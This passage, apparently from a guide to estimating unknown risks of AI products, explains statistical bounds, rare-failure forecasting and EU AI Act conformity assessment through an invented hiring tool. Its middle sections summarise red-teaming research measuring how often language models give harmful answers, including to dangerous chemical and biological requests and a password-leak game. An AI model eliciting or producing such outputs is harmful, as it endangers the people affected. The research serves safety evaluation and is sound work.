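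That seems a better answer for a contrast agent, but an unplanned use of an AI product often has no established equivalent. A provider that picks its own starting belief can also pick one that makes its product look safer. It should report the plain 3/n next to any adjusted figure and explain where the starting belief came from.

### The Good-Turing estimate

The rule of three works only for a harm already named. To estimate how often people will do something new, a provider can use a formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), the formula came out of Good's code-breaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

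The provider takes a random sample of sessions, sorts them by kind of use, and counts the kinds that appear exactly once. Suppose there are 18 of these in 600 sessions with the ranking tool. One recruiter scored their own CV out of curiosity, for example, and another used the scores to decide who would get forklift training. The estimate is:

share of future sessions of an unseen kind ≈ 18 ÷ 600 = 3%

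To see why this works, suppose one session is removed at random. Its kind will be missing from the other 599 only if the session was one of the 18. The next real session is in almost the same position as the removed one, provided it comes from the same mix of users and tasks.

The estimate can be quite uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves a bound on the error that holds for any mix of kinds. For 600 sessions and 95% confidence, the bound is about 21 percentage points either way, so it doesn't rule out a true share of 24%. Lowering it to one percentage point would take about 260,000 sessions. The error is usually much smaller than the bound, and treating the 18 as an ordinary random count gives a range of roughly 2 to 5%.

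The answer also depends on how finely the data are divided into kinds. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) applied related ideas to wristbands and other sensors that recognise what a person is doing. Dividing 14 activities by the sensor's angle and the intensity of movement gave 78 kinds and left more of the data in kinds with few examples. With still finer divisions, about 95% of the data were in kinds that appeared fewer than five times. They found the same percentage in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis.

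Pal and colleagues present this match as evidence that the method works across fields. A simpler explanation is that dividing any small sample into enough categories leaves few cases in each. They also calculated these results from observed frequencies, which give unseen kinds a probability of zero. The 95% therefore describes kinds that were rare in the data, not kinds missing from it.

The ranking tool's provider could count all decisions about current staff as one kind of use, or count redundancy, promotion and training separately. It should fix the categories before it looks at the sessions, and separate two uses only if they could harm different people or harm them in different ways. It also helps to report the estimates for a shorter and a longer list of categories, so readers can see how much they depend on how uses are sorted. If the shorter list has five kinds of use that appear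 once and the longer one has 60, the estimates are 0.8% and 10%.

The 3% is a share of sessions, so it could be one popular use or hundreds of rare ones. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the minimum number of kinds of use not yet seen. It divides the square of the number of kinds seen once by twice the number seen twice. With 18 kinds seen once and nine seen twice, the formula gives a minimum of 18 unseen kinds (18² ÷ 18). Neither formula shows whether any of the unseen uses are harmful.

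*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the same statistics to automated software testing, treating each behaviour of a program as a species to be discovered. If testing has found no errors, the chance that the next input reveals one can't exceed the chance that it reveals something new, because an error would be new. This holds only if the next input is produced in the same way as the earlier ones.

Many testing tools steer towards promising inputs, which biases the estimate. In Böhme's experiments, which ran for a combined 8.2 months on six programs, this bias shrank as testing continued. People whose job is to make a product fail also steer, but far less predictably, so a provider shouldn't apply the formula to their sessions.

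### Forecasting the worst queries

Language models add another difficulty because they can answer the same query safely 9,999 times and harmfully the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. The model responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each 10,000 times.

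Replaying past conversations, as Williams and colleagues did in Deployment Simulation, gives too few examples to measure such rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a randomly sampled answer to it shows a particular behaviour. This shows how close a query comes to causing a failure, even if no failure occurs. A query with an elicitation probability of 0.0001 produces the behaviour about once in 10,000 attempts.

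Their method estimates the elicitation probability of every query in a test set and takes the ten highest. It converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plots the scores against the logarithm of how rare such queries are. If the points lie close to a straight line, researchers can extend the line to queries too rare to appear in the test set. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs, gives some reason to expect a straight line, but doesn't guarantee one.

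In practice, the straight line means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time queries become ten times rarer. Suppose the top 1% of queries reach a probability of one in a million and the top 0.1% reach one in 10,000. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third, and the forecast continues the pattern:

| Share of queries | −ln p | Probability reached |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 13.8 | 0.0001% (measured) |
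| Top 0.1% | 9.2 | 0.01% (measured) |
| Top 0.01% | 6.1 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| Top 0.001% | 4.1 | 1.7% (forecast) |

A provider that tried 1,000 such queries once each would almost certainly see no failure. Yet it should expect one query in 100,000 to cause a failure about once in 60 attempts. (Two points are enough for this illustration. The real method fits its line to ten.)

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

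The average error was still about 1.7 orders of magnitude, or roughly fiftyfold. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than a factor of ten, the others must have been off by more than a thousandfold on average. Many of the probabilities were so small that these errors hardly matter, but a provider doesn't know in advance which forecasts will be badly wrong. Most of the tests also measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but leaves out other wordings of the same information.

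### Training models whose failures are easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models. This can happen when the larger set contains a rare kind of input missing from the small test set, so the line describes only the common kinds.

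A better forecasting formula won't help if a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model itself during training. They repeatedly split the inputs at random into a small set and a large one, use the small set to forecast the worst results in the large one, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, the special training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. In a simulated grid where an agent had to avoid traps, it reduced the error by a factor of 14, but training the agent to do its task better reduced it about as much, by a factor of 15. The special training did better only after the researchers also corrected the forecasts for their typical error (a factor of 52 compared with 26).

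A model can become more predictable and less safe at the same time. When the researchers trained without a safeguard in the password game, the forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. They prevented this increase by using only adjustments that would lower an input's risk.

The idea is promising for providers that need to repeat the same forecast for every update. But the largest model trained had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the researchers designed both main tests so that the original forecast would usually fail.

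### Why a new setting breaks all three calculations

The rule of three, the Good-Turing estimate and the extreme-value forecast are all valid only if future cases resemble the sample, and cases from an unanticipated setting do not.

Suppose each of the 3,000 clean applications in the ranking tool's test arrived as a separate file. The provider then sells the tool to temp agencies, which put several people's forms into one file, and the tool gives 5% of the applicants in these combined files somebody else's score. If agencies supply 20,000 of the next 200,000 applications, the tool will make 1,000 mix-ups, a rate of 0.5%, which is five times the test's upper bound of 0.1%. Another 3,000 clean applications from the original firms would have halved the bound and made it even more misleading.

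The Good-Turing estimate fails for the same reason. If agency consultants have different tasks from warehouse recruiters, far more than 3% of their sessions could be new kinds of use. The estimate relies on the 18 kinds of use that appeared only once in the recruiters' sessions, which give no information about how varied the consultants' work is.

Schwarzer and Niekum measured the effect on the extreme-value forecast. When the small set contained only the mildest attempts to get the password and the large set contained the rest, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Their training corrected this too, but it needed samples from the harsher setting, which a provider won't have if it hasn't anticipated that setting.

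Even a small change in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the target model. One request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had about a one in 8 million chance of getting a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, while a reworded version had a 28% chance. The researchers could still predict the highest risk among requests they had held back. But they had split the rewordings at random, so most of the held-back requests were probably variants of ones already measured. People in a new country or profession may phrase their requests in ways that no such set of rewordings includes.

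In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers to prompts that a computer generates from a fixed formula. Changing the formula changed the estimates substantially, and the researchers say that readers should not treat the results as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

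A provider can at least include the untested settings in its sums. With no trials in a setting, the only safe upper bound for the risk there is 100%. If 2% of future applications will come from such settings, the overall bound is:

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 2.1%

That is 21,000 possible mix-ups in a million applications instead of 1,000. This bound is very pessimistic because it assumes that every untested application goes wrong, but it shows where more work would help. Extra tests in familiar settings could lower it by at most 0.1 percentage points, while keeping the tool out of untested settings would lower it by 2.

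### What a count of surprises can show

Developers of self-driving cars have a similar problem, because a car can complete millions of test miles and then meet something new. UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough for a particular use. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) explains that the standard sets out claims the developer must support but does not prescribe particular tests.

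The safety case must also remain valid after release. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes the standard's "safety performance indicators", which are measurements tied to the safety case that cover near misses as well as crashes. A surprise here is an event that contradicts the safety case or that its developers never considered, whether or not it hurts anyone.

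Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that rare events can be common when added together. Suppose 1,000 different hazards each occur once in 100 million miles. A car will meet one of them every 100,000 miles on average, and fixing one hazard prevents only a thousandth of those encounters. After 100 million miles of driving, developers will still not have seen about 370 of the hazards, which together occur about once every 270,000 miles. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites Koopman's 2018 talk on this, "The heavy tail safety ceiling".

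Counting surprises helps an assessor find out whether they come from a few causes or many rare ones. Suppose a provider fixes the cause of every surprise. If it counts nine surprises in the first 10,000 uses, four in the next 10,000 and one in the 10,000 after that, a few causes were probably responsible for most of them. If it counts nine, eight and nine, there are probably many rare causes, and fixing them individually won't make the product much safer. The provider should narrow the permitted uses instead.

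A surprise count can also show that a setting has changed, which the three calculations can't do. If the ranking tool's rate jumps from one surprise per 10,000 applications to 12 per 10,000 in the month when temp agencies start using it, the old estimates no longer apply. The provider can act on this before it knows what the surprises have in common.

The method depends on people noticing and reporting surprises. A test driver will almost certainly notice a near-collision, but a wrong score in hiring often goes unnoticed. Fewer reports may also mean that staff have stopped bothering to write them. The provider should therefore check a random sample of cases by hand and compare the surprises it finds with those that staff reported.

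### For and against putting numbers on unknown harms

The rule of three gives an estimate of how often a fault will appear if use continues as before, which is a weaker claim than that no fault exists. Critics of such estimates can point to Hamlet and Taylor, cited by Böhme, who held that no amount of testing without a failure justifies any confidence that a program has no faults. They are right, but their argument applies only to the stronger claim.

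A more practical objection is that people remember numbers and forget the conditions. Someone preparing a sales presentation will include "below 0.1%" and leave out "at four firms, with one form per file". A provider can also improve its figure by running more easy trials, without making the product safer. Koopman and Wagner warn that test campaigns for cars can consist of "easy" miles.

Cautious estimates can also mislead. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn screening programme in which about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative before one tested positive for a rare disorder. Using the rule of three's upper bound for the rate of false alarms, the chance that she had the disorder was only 1.8%. Using a realistic estimate of that rate, it was 5.3%. A chatbot provider could make the same mistake with software that detects users in crisis. If it assumed the highest plausible rate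 of false alarms, it would be too quick to dismiss a real crisis.

Drug companies face a milder version of this problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that regulatory guidance calls for the rule of three when a side effect never occurred in the trials but appeared after approval. If the trials were small, this can make the side effect seem more frequent than it is.

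The case for numerical estimates is that without them, people tend to treat "none found" as "none". A calculation also shows when there have been far too few tests to support a claim. A provider that says severe harm occurs in fewer than one in a million uses needs about 3 million trials without severe harm to support this, so 3,000 is far too few. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the calculation's assumptions, because when they are wrong, the provider usually has even less evidence than it thought.

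These numbers are therefore more useful for rejecting a claim of safety than for proving one. A provider should calculate them and state the tested setting in the same sentence as the result. The only figure it should give for an untested setting is an upper bound of 100%.

### Deciding whether to release

No provider can eliminate unknown risks, so each must decide what to do with a product that, as far as anyone knows, meets its criteria for acceptable risk. Koopman and Wagner argue that developers of self-driving cars can't gather conclusive evidence before release, because that might take billions of miles of driving. They would allow a release if the evidence supports a reasonable expectation of safety, the engineering is rigorous, and the developer is committed to learning from every incident and near miss. They oppose releasing a car that its developers suspect is unsafe and then waiting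 for crashes, or setting low standards on the assumption that updates can fix problems later.

This approach suits products whose near misses are visible and much more common than serious harm, so it suits hiring tools less well. The provider has to do more checking itself when harm is less visible. The approach also exposes people to an uncertain risk so that the developer can learn, and they may not have agreed to this and may gain nothing from it.

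Restricting how a product is used is the most direct response to an untested setting, as long as software enforces the limit, for example by rejecting files that contain more than one form.

Releasing a product in stages limits how many people an unexpected harm can affect. The rule of three can help a provider choose the size of each stage. If the provider has checked n uses and found no harm, and the next stage will have k times as many uses, the upper bound for that stage is about 3k cases of harm. A stage with ten times as many uses could therefore produce up to about 30 cases, and one with three times as many up to about nine. If the provider would not accept even one case, this bound can rule out even the first stage.

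Each stage needs stopping rules that are written beforehand, as for a field test, and that allow for chance. If harm occurs on average once in 10,000 uses and the provider considers that rate acceptable, a stage of 5,000 uses still has a 39% chance of at least one case. Stopping at the first case is reasonable for severe harm, but for minor harm it would often halt an acceptable product.

Extra checks help most when they don't depend on knowing the hazard in advance. A filter for a known type of error will miss a new type, but a right to appeal to a person, a delay before a decision takes effect, or an easy way to reverse the decision can limit many kinds of harm.

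If the harm could be severe and irreversible, and no restriction, staged release or check makes the risk acceptable, the provider should not release the product. It may be able to release a narrower one. For example, a company that can't show its chatbot is safe for people in a mental health crisis could still sell a tool that only checks spelling.

The invented provider decides to release its ranking tool in three stages, and only to warehouse firms that meet its operating conditions. The table starts from the 3,000 clean checks and assumes every later check is clean too. All the numbers are invented.

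| Stage | Firms | Applications | Checked by hand | Upper bound on mix-ups in this stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6 |
| 2 | 20 | 27,000 | 9,000 | 9 |
| 3 | 60 | 200,000 a year | 10,000 a year | 33 a year |

The bounds depend on the number of applications checked, not the number processed. Without any checks in the second stage, the bound for the third stage would be 67 a year, even if no customer had complained.

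The provider also writes down its stopping rules. If even one mix-up causes someone to lose an interview, the provider pauses the tool at every firm until the team finds the cause. If there are three surprises in a month, it holds the release at its current stage. A firm that uses the tool to score its current staff loses access. Either the owner or the checker named in the risk management file can order a pause without asking the sales department.

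The plan does not include temp agencies, and the provider refuses to sell to them until it has tested the tool on their files, which can contain several people's forms. The sales department points out that agencies would double the company's revenue and that the tool has made no mistakes in 3,000 applications, but none of those applications came from a file like that.

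## From risk assessment to conformity assessment

The provider of the hypothetical ranking tool now has a hazard log, test reports and a staged release plan. Under the AI Act's high-risk rules, it also needs a conformity assessment before the first sale. The assessment checks the tool against Articles 8 to 15, which cover risk management but also data, technical documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy and security.

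In the risk assessment, the provider decides which hazards matter and what to do about them. In the conformity assessment, the provider or an outside body checks that this work was done and follows the rules, and that the records match the product. The first question about the legal requirements in the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessment Guide* (2025) is whether a risk management system is in place, and a provider can truthfully answer yes even if it searched poorly for hazards.

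If the team had never thought of the redundancy use, the hazard log would have no row for it. An assessor would find no control to verify and no failed test, and the documentation would match the product. Annex IV of the Act, which lists what the technical documentation must contain, makes such a gap easy to overlook because it requires developers to describe foreseeable unintended outcomes in view of the intended purpose. An assessor has to look beyond the documentation to find a missed use.

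### Internal control by the provider

The conformity assessment procedure depends on why a system is high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of hiring tools must use internal control, which involves no outside body. The same applies to every other area in Annex III except biometrics.

Internal control has three checks, which Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024) reproduces. The provider:

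- verifies that its quality management system, the rules and responsibilities by which it develops and maintains its products, complies with Article 17;
- examines the technical documentation to judge whether the system meets the requirements;
- verifies that its design and development process and its post-market monitoring are consistent with that documentation.

These checks require no new tests. The provider uses the test reports it already has, so a use that nobody tested during the risk assessment remains untested. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

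A careful provider can still catch mistakes at this point, for example by having someone outside the ranking tool's development team pick ten controls from the hazard log and try to get around each one in the version about to go on sale. This could reveal a disabled safeguard, since developers sometimes switch one off for a demonstration and forget to switch it back on.

### Assessment by a notified body

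A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a member state has designated to assess products. Providers of biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces in public places, must use one unless they have fully applied harmonised standards or "common specifications", which the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. Providers that have done so may choose internal control instead.

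Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body first assesses the provider's quality management system and then the technical documentation of the particular AI system. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and it must run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It can examine the trained model itself only after other reasonable means have failed.

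If the system passes, the body issues a certificate, possibly with conditions. If the training data fall short, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the body audits the provider periodically and may test the system again.

Assessment by a notified body is a much tougher check than internal control, but it starts from the same documents. So a notified body might accept thorough tests of a face-identification system at an airport without asking how the system would work outside a football ground on a rainy evening.

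### Products already under sector law

Some AI systems are part of products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. Providers of these systems follow the assessment procedure in the product's safety law, and the AI Act's requirements become part of that assessment. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that most of these laws use a common set of eight procedures, which differ in how much an outside body is involved.

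Jacobs and colleagues criticise how this arrangement decides which products are high-risk. An AI system in a product counts as high-risk only if the sector law already requires a third-party assessment of that product. Lawmakers mostly wrote those laws with other dangers in mind. If a maker may assess its own product because the mechanical dangers are slight, adding an AI component that behaves differently with each user won't necessarily trigger a third-party assessment. Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's national accreditation body, which checks the competence of assessors, so their employer has a stake in the subject. Their criticism is still convincing, because the test depends on the risks the product posed without AI.

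The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept this test but changed several details. Notified bodies that already work under a sector law may also assess the AI requirements, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. New codes specify which technologies a body is competent to assess, and one of them includes agents. A manufacturer that sector law allows to assess its own product may do so only if it applies harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

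The regulation also moved machinery out of this group. An AI safety component in a warehouse robot will fall under the machinery law. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

### What harmonised standards change

A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Without one, it can still comply, but it has to work out and justify its own way of meeting each requirement.

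CEN-CENELEC published the first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management, in July 2026, and it became harmonised in October. The standard supports Article 17, which concerns how a provider organises its work, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* exaggerates when it says "This standard changes everything." *prEN 18286*, the draft text published by the Greek standards body ELOT, explains "quality" as compliance with the Act's requirements for providers. A company could follow EN 18286 faithfully and still have no entry for redundancies in its hazard log.

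CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, matters more for unplanned uses. Under the draft, verifying conformity includes showing that the overall residual risk is acceptable for reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as for the intended purpose. An annex lists the parts of the Act that the standard is meant to cover, and providers should read it before relying on the rest.

New standards will change the evidence used to assess hiring tools, but the procedure will still be internal control. Biometrics providers must use a notified body, which is an outside assessor, until there are standards for Articles 8 to 15, so EN 18286 alone doesn't exempt them. Once those standards exist, a provider that applies them in full may assess itself, which is reasonable only if the standards are good at exposing missed hazards.

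### The new dates and the case for delay

Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for hiring tools and other Annex III systems, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for AI in products covered by sector law.

The regulation's preamble gives two main reasons: the standards were late, and so were the national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements, which made compliance more expensive than lawmakers had expected. The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk and released only a draft, open for comment until 23 June, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

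Critics object to the delay for opposite reasons. Law scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that postponing the demands doesn't solve the problem. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". People who want stronger protection can object that job applicants will go another 16 months without it because institutions missed their own deadlines.

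The delay also allows more systems to be exempt. The rules don't apply to a system that went on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) One lawful sale is enough to exempt later copies of the same type and model. If the ranking tool's provider makes its first sale in November 2027, it can keep selling that design for years without a conformity assessment. It might also sell the tool to firms whose applicants use another language, if translating the menus doesn't count as a significant design change.

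Some delay was justified, since a provider assessing itself in August 2026 would have had no harmonised standard to work from. The exemption is harder to defend, because it rewards providers that hurry to release a product before the date. A later deadline for older systems would have given companies time without leaving some products exempt indefinitely.

The Commission proposed linking the dates to the availability of standards, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed ones. Companies can plan around fixed dates, but if prEN 18228 comes out in March 2027 as planned, they will have only eight months to apply it, and any further delay will shorten that.

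### When a change requires a new assessment

A provider must carry out a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if it is made after release, the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires the new assessment even if the modified system stays with its current user.

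Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department reconfigures the tool to evaluate current employees for promotion, feeds it attendance data and performance reviews, and adds a function that analyses videos of candidates. Schnurr considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification. The paper appeared in a series to which Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input, but companies that sell or use such tools have little reason to welcome this conclusion.

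Schnurr's variants are harder:

- The retailer uses the unchanged tool for all its vacancies.
- It regularly retrains the model on the past year's applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and the cut-off in the vendor's own settings menu.
- The vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy.

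The paper leaves these cases open. The settings menu seems the easiest to resolve, since a vendor that offers a range of weights should have assessed the whole range. Applying the tool to all vacancies deserves suspicion, because a model trained to predict who stays in a shop job may be poor at predicting who stays in accounting. This change might be overlooked because it requires no engineering work.

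A provider that describes many possible changes in its initial assessment will need fewer new assessments. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice because it affects how much reassessment others have to do later. A broad description is useful only if the provider has also tested the changes it describes, such as use in other languages.

Under internal control, the provider decides whether a change is substantial. The notified-body procedure instead requires the provider to report any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose, and the body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. This may be the greatest advantage of an outside assessor, because a provider is most tempted to call a change minor when a new assessment would delay a sale.

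### Changes agreed in advance

Under Article 43(4), changes to systems that continue to learn after release are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. For other systems, a provider can rely on the definition of substantial modification, which excludes changes planned in the initial assessment.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a stricter version. Under a law passed in 2022, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. In its guidance, the FDA asks the manufacturer to describe the planned changes, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as the device keeps its intended use.

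The main difference is that the FDA reviews the plan before anyone relies on it, whereas an EU provider under internal control accepts its own plan. Neither system covers someone who uses an unchanged product for a new purpose, because the plans concern only changes to the product.

A plan that is sound for one product can also cause problems in others. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital connects four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates the risk of surgery, and its scores affect the anaesthetic doses that system B suggests and the alarm thresholds of system C on the ward. System D uses the output of system C to help allocate beds. The vendor of system A then retrains it, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. Systems B and C now receive scores unlike those their vendors tested them with, so system C may miss patients whose condition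 is getting worse, even though nobody has modified it. Entries in the plan for system A should therefore require the vendor to tell customers which outputs will shift and by how much.

The invented provider's plan could read:

> Every six months we retrain the model on new applications for warehouse jobs, written in the main language. The data must include applicants whom firms interviewed despite low scores. We release the new model only if it meets every criterion in the risk management file, including the one for applicants with gaps in their CVs. We notify customers two weeks before scores change. The plan does not cover new languages, new kinds of job or decisions about current staff.

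### When somebody else changes the product

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a customer or another company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not classified as high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must still help the new provider, and the 2026 amendments allow fines if it doesn't.

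A company that builds a CV-filtering tool on a licensed general-purpose system clearly becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Schnurr finds it less clear whether a firm becomes one when it gives all its employees an AI assistant and HR staff use it to summarise CVs and compare candidates. A low threshold would turn many ordinary employers into providers. A reasonable test would be whether the firm has set up a procedure, such as a shared prompt that every recruiter must use, or individuals occasionally ask the assistant for help. Article 25 suits agents even less well, since the agent itself may choose the high-risk step.

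The rule on changing a system's purpose also leaves a gap for tools that are already high-risk. It covers only systems "not classified as high-risk", so it doesn't apply when an employer uses a hiring tool on its current staff. The employer becomes the provider only if it substantially modifies the system, which requires a change to the system. One could argue that a new purpose is such a change, since the definition mentions the intended purpose. But the definition treats the new purpose as the result of a change, so uploading different applications to an unchanged tool is probably misuse. The employer remains a deployer and breaches its duty under Article 26 to follow the instructions.

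An employer that carefully adapts a hiring tool to select staff for redundancy, with new data and tests, must complete a conformity assessment. But an employer that selects them by feeding their old job applications into the unmodified tool probably doesn't have to, although this use is more dangerous.

### Compliant systems that still present a risk

Authorities can still act against a product after it passes a conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Article 82* covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. A national market surveillance authority evaluates the system and consults the relevant body for fundamental rights, such as an equality body. If the authority finds a risk, it must require the provider or another responsible company to remove that risk, and can set a deadline. The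 provider must correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU. The Commission then decides whether the national measure was justified.

Article 82 is especially useful for unplanned uses because the authority doesn't have to show that the provider should have foreseen the problem. Suppose the ranking tool's provider followed Article 9 in full, but 12 of its customers get around the tool's safeguards by retyping old applications. The authority could still require the provider to stop displaying scores and show only a reading order.

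The weakness is that the authority has to learn about the risk first. Providers must report serious incidents, but an employee who never hears about the score can't complain about it. Equality bodies can ask to see a provider's documentation, though under the 2026 amendments their requests go through the market surveillance authority.

### Self-assessment and outside assessors

Under internal control, the provider sets the criteria for acceptable risk, runs the tests, judges the results and loses revenue if the product fails. Nobody outside the company has to see the file before the first sale, which is a serious weakness.

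Defenders of self-assessment can point out that providers know their products best and are still responsible for what they sign. Horion, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons on the related question of classification, says the result "combines flexibility with accountability". That accountability depends on authorities checking a fair number of files after products are released, and the EU postponed the rules partly because many of those authorities were not ready.

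A better argument for internal control is that if every hiring tool needed a notified body now, providers would probably wait a long time for an assessor who understood recruitment. Article 43(6) allows the Commission to extend the notified-body procedure to hiring and other areas later. The Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough capable notified bodies. To judge how well internal control prevents harm, it will need to compare providers' files with the harms people later report.

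Outside assessors have conflicts of interest too. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers. An assessor that often refuses certificates may lose customers to one that doesn't.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel, and the notified body that had certified its quality system missed it. That body, Germany's TÜV Rheinland, visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, but never had the implants inspected. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine devices, though they had to act on evidence of a problem. EU law now requires unannounced audits for medical devices, but Annex VII of the AI Act requires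 periodic audits without specifying that any should be unannounced.

That case involved fraud, but a provider that misses a use has usually made an honest mistake and has no reason to hide anything. An outsider can therefore help a great deal if they do more than read the file. The provider can give the outsider the product, the manual and the sales material, and ask for a list of unplanned uses and hazards before showing them the hazard log.

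Comparing the two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both have missed. Suppose the provider lists 40 hazards, the outsider lists 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The provider found 80% of the outsider's hazards (24 ÷ 30). If it found the same share of all hazards, there are about 50 in total (40 ÷ 0.8). The two lists together contain 46, so about four are still missing. The true number is probably higher, because both lists are likely to include the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones. Even so, a provider can learn more about missed hazards from this estimate than from a certificate, and any company using internal control can make the comparison voluntarily.

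### Who must reassess the applicant-ranking tool

The hypothetical provider completes its internal control and makes its first sale on 10 January 2028, after the high-risk rules have begun to apply. Who must carry out a new conformity assessment depends on who makes a change and what they change.

| Use | What happens | New conformity assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | A manager retypes the staff's old applications to get them past the tool's checks | Probably none |
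| Redundancy | A warehouse firm adds attendance data and retrains the tool to rank its staff | By the warehouse firm, before it uses the altered tool |
| New language | The provider translates the menus and offers the tool abroad | By the provider, before the offer goes out |
| New language | A customer opens a site abroad and enters applications from there, without telling the provider | Unclear, probably none |
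| Tenants | A private landlord uses somebody else's login | None |
| Tenants | The provider advertises the same tool to landlords | By the provider, before the first such sale |

In the first case, the manager's firm isn't following the instructions. The provider doesn't need a new conformity assessment, but it must update its risk assessment as soon as it learns what happened, and may have to strengthen the control. If it changes the tool to do so, it must also check whether the change is substantial.

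In the second case, the warehouse firm becomes the provider of the altered tool and needs technical documentation, a quality management system and tests on current staff. Few warehouse firms could produce these, so in practice the requirements stop them from altering the tool. The original provider must help, and it can hardly avoid this duty by stating that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, because the tool is already high-risk.

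If the provider offers the product abroad, its intended purpose changes, so the provider must complete a new assessment first. If the customer uses the product at a new site abroad, the case resembles Schnurr's example of a retailer that extends an unchanged tool to more vacancies. A language check in the software would settle the matter better than a legal argument.

The landlord's use is the furthest from what the provider assessed, yet it requires no new conformity assessment, because nobody has changed the tool and Annex III does not list tenant selection by private landlords. The European Commission's summary does mention credit scoring for loans among essential services, so a landlord who uses the score to judge whether someone can pay the rent may come close to a listed use. The warehouse employer that rents rooms to seasonal staff is closer still, because Annex III covers decisions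 that affect the terms of a working relationship, and a room that comes with the job could be one of those terms.

The provider's risk assessment should cover tenants regardless of how a lawyer would classify them, because a family that loses a flat due to a warehouse score suffers the same harm whether or not Annex III mentions housing.

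## Detecting new uses after release and reopening the assessment

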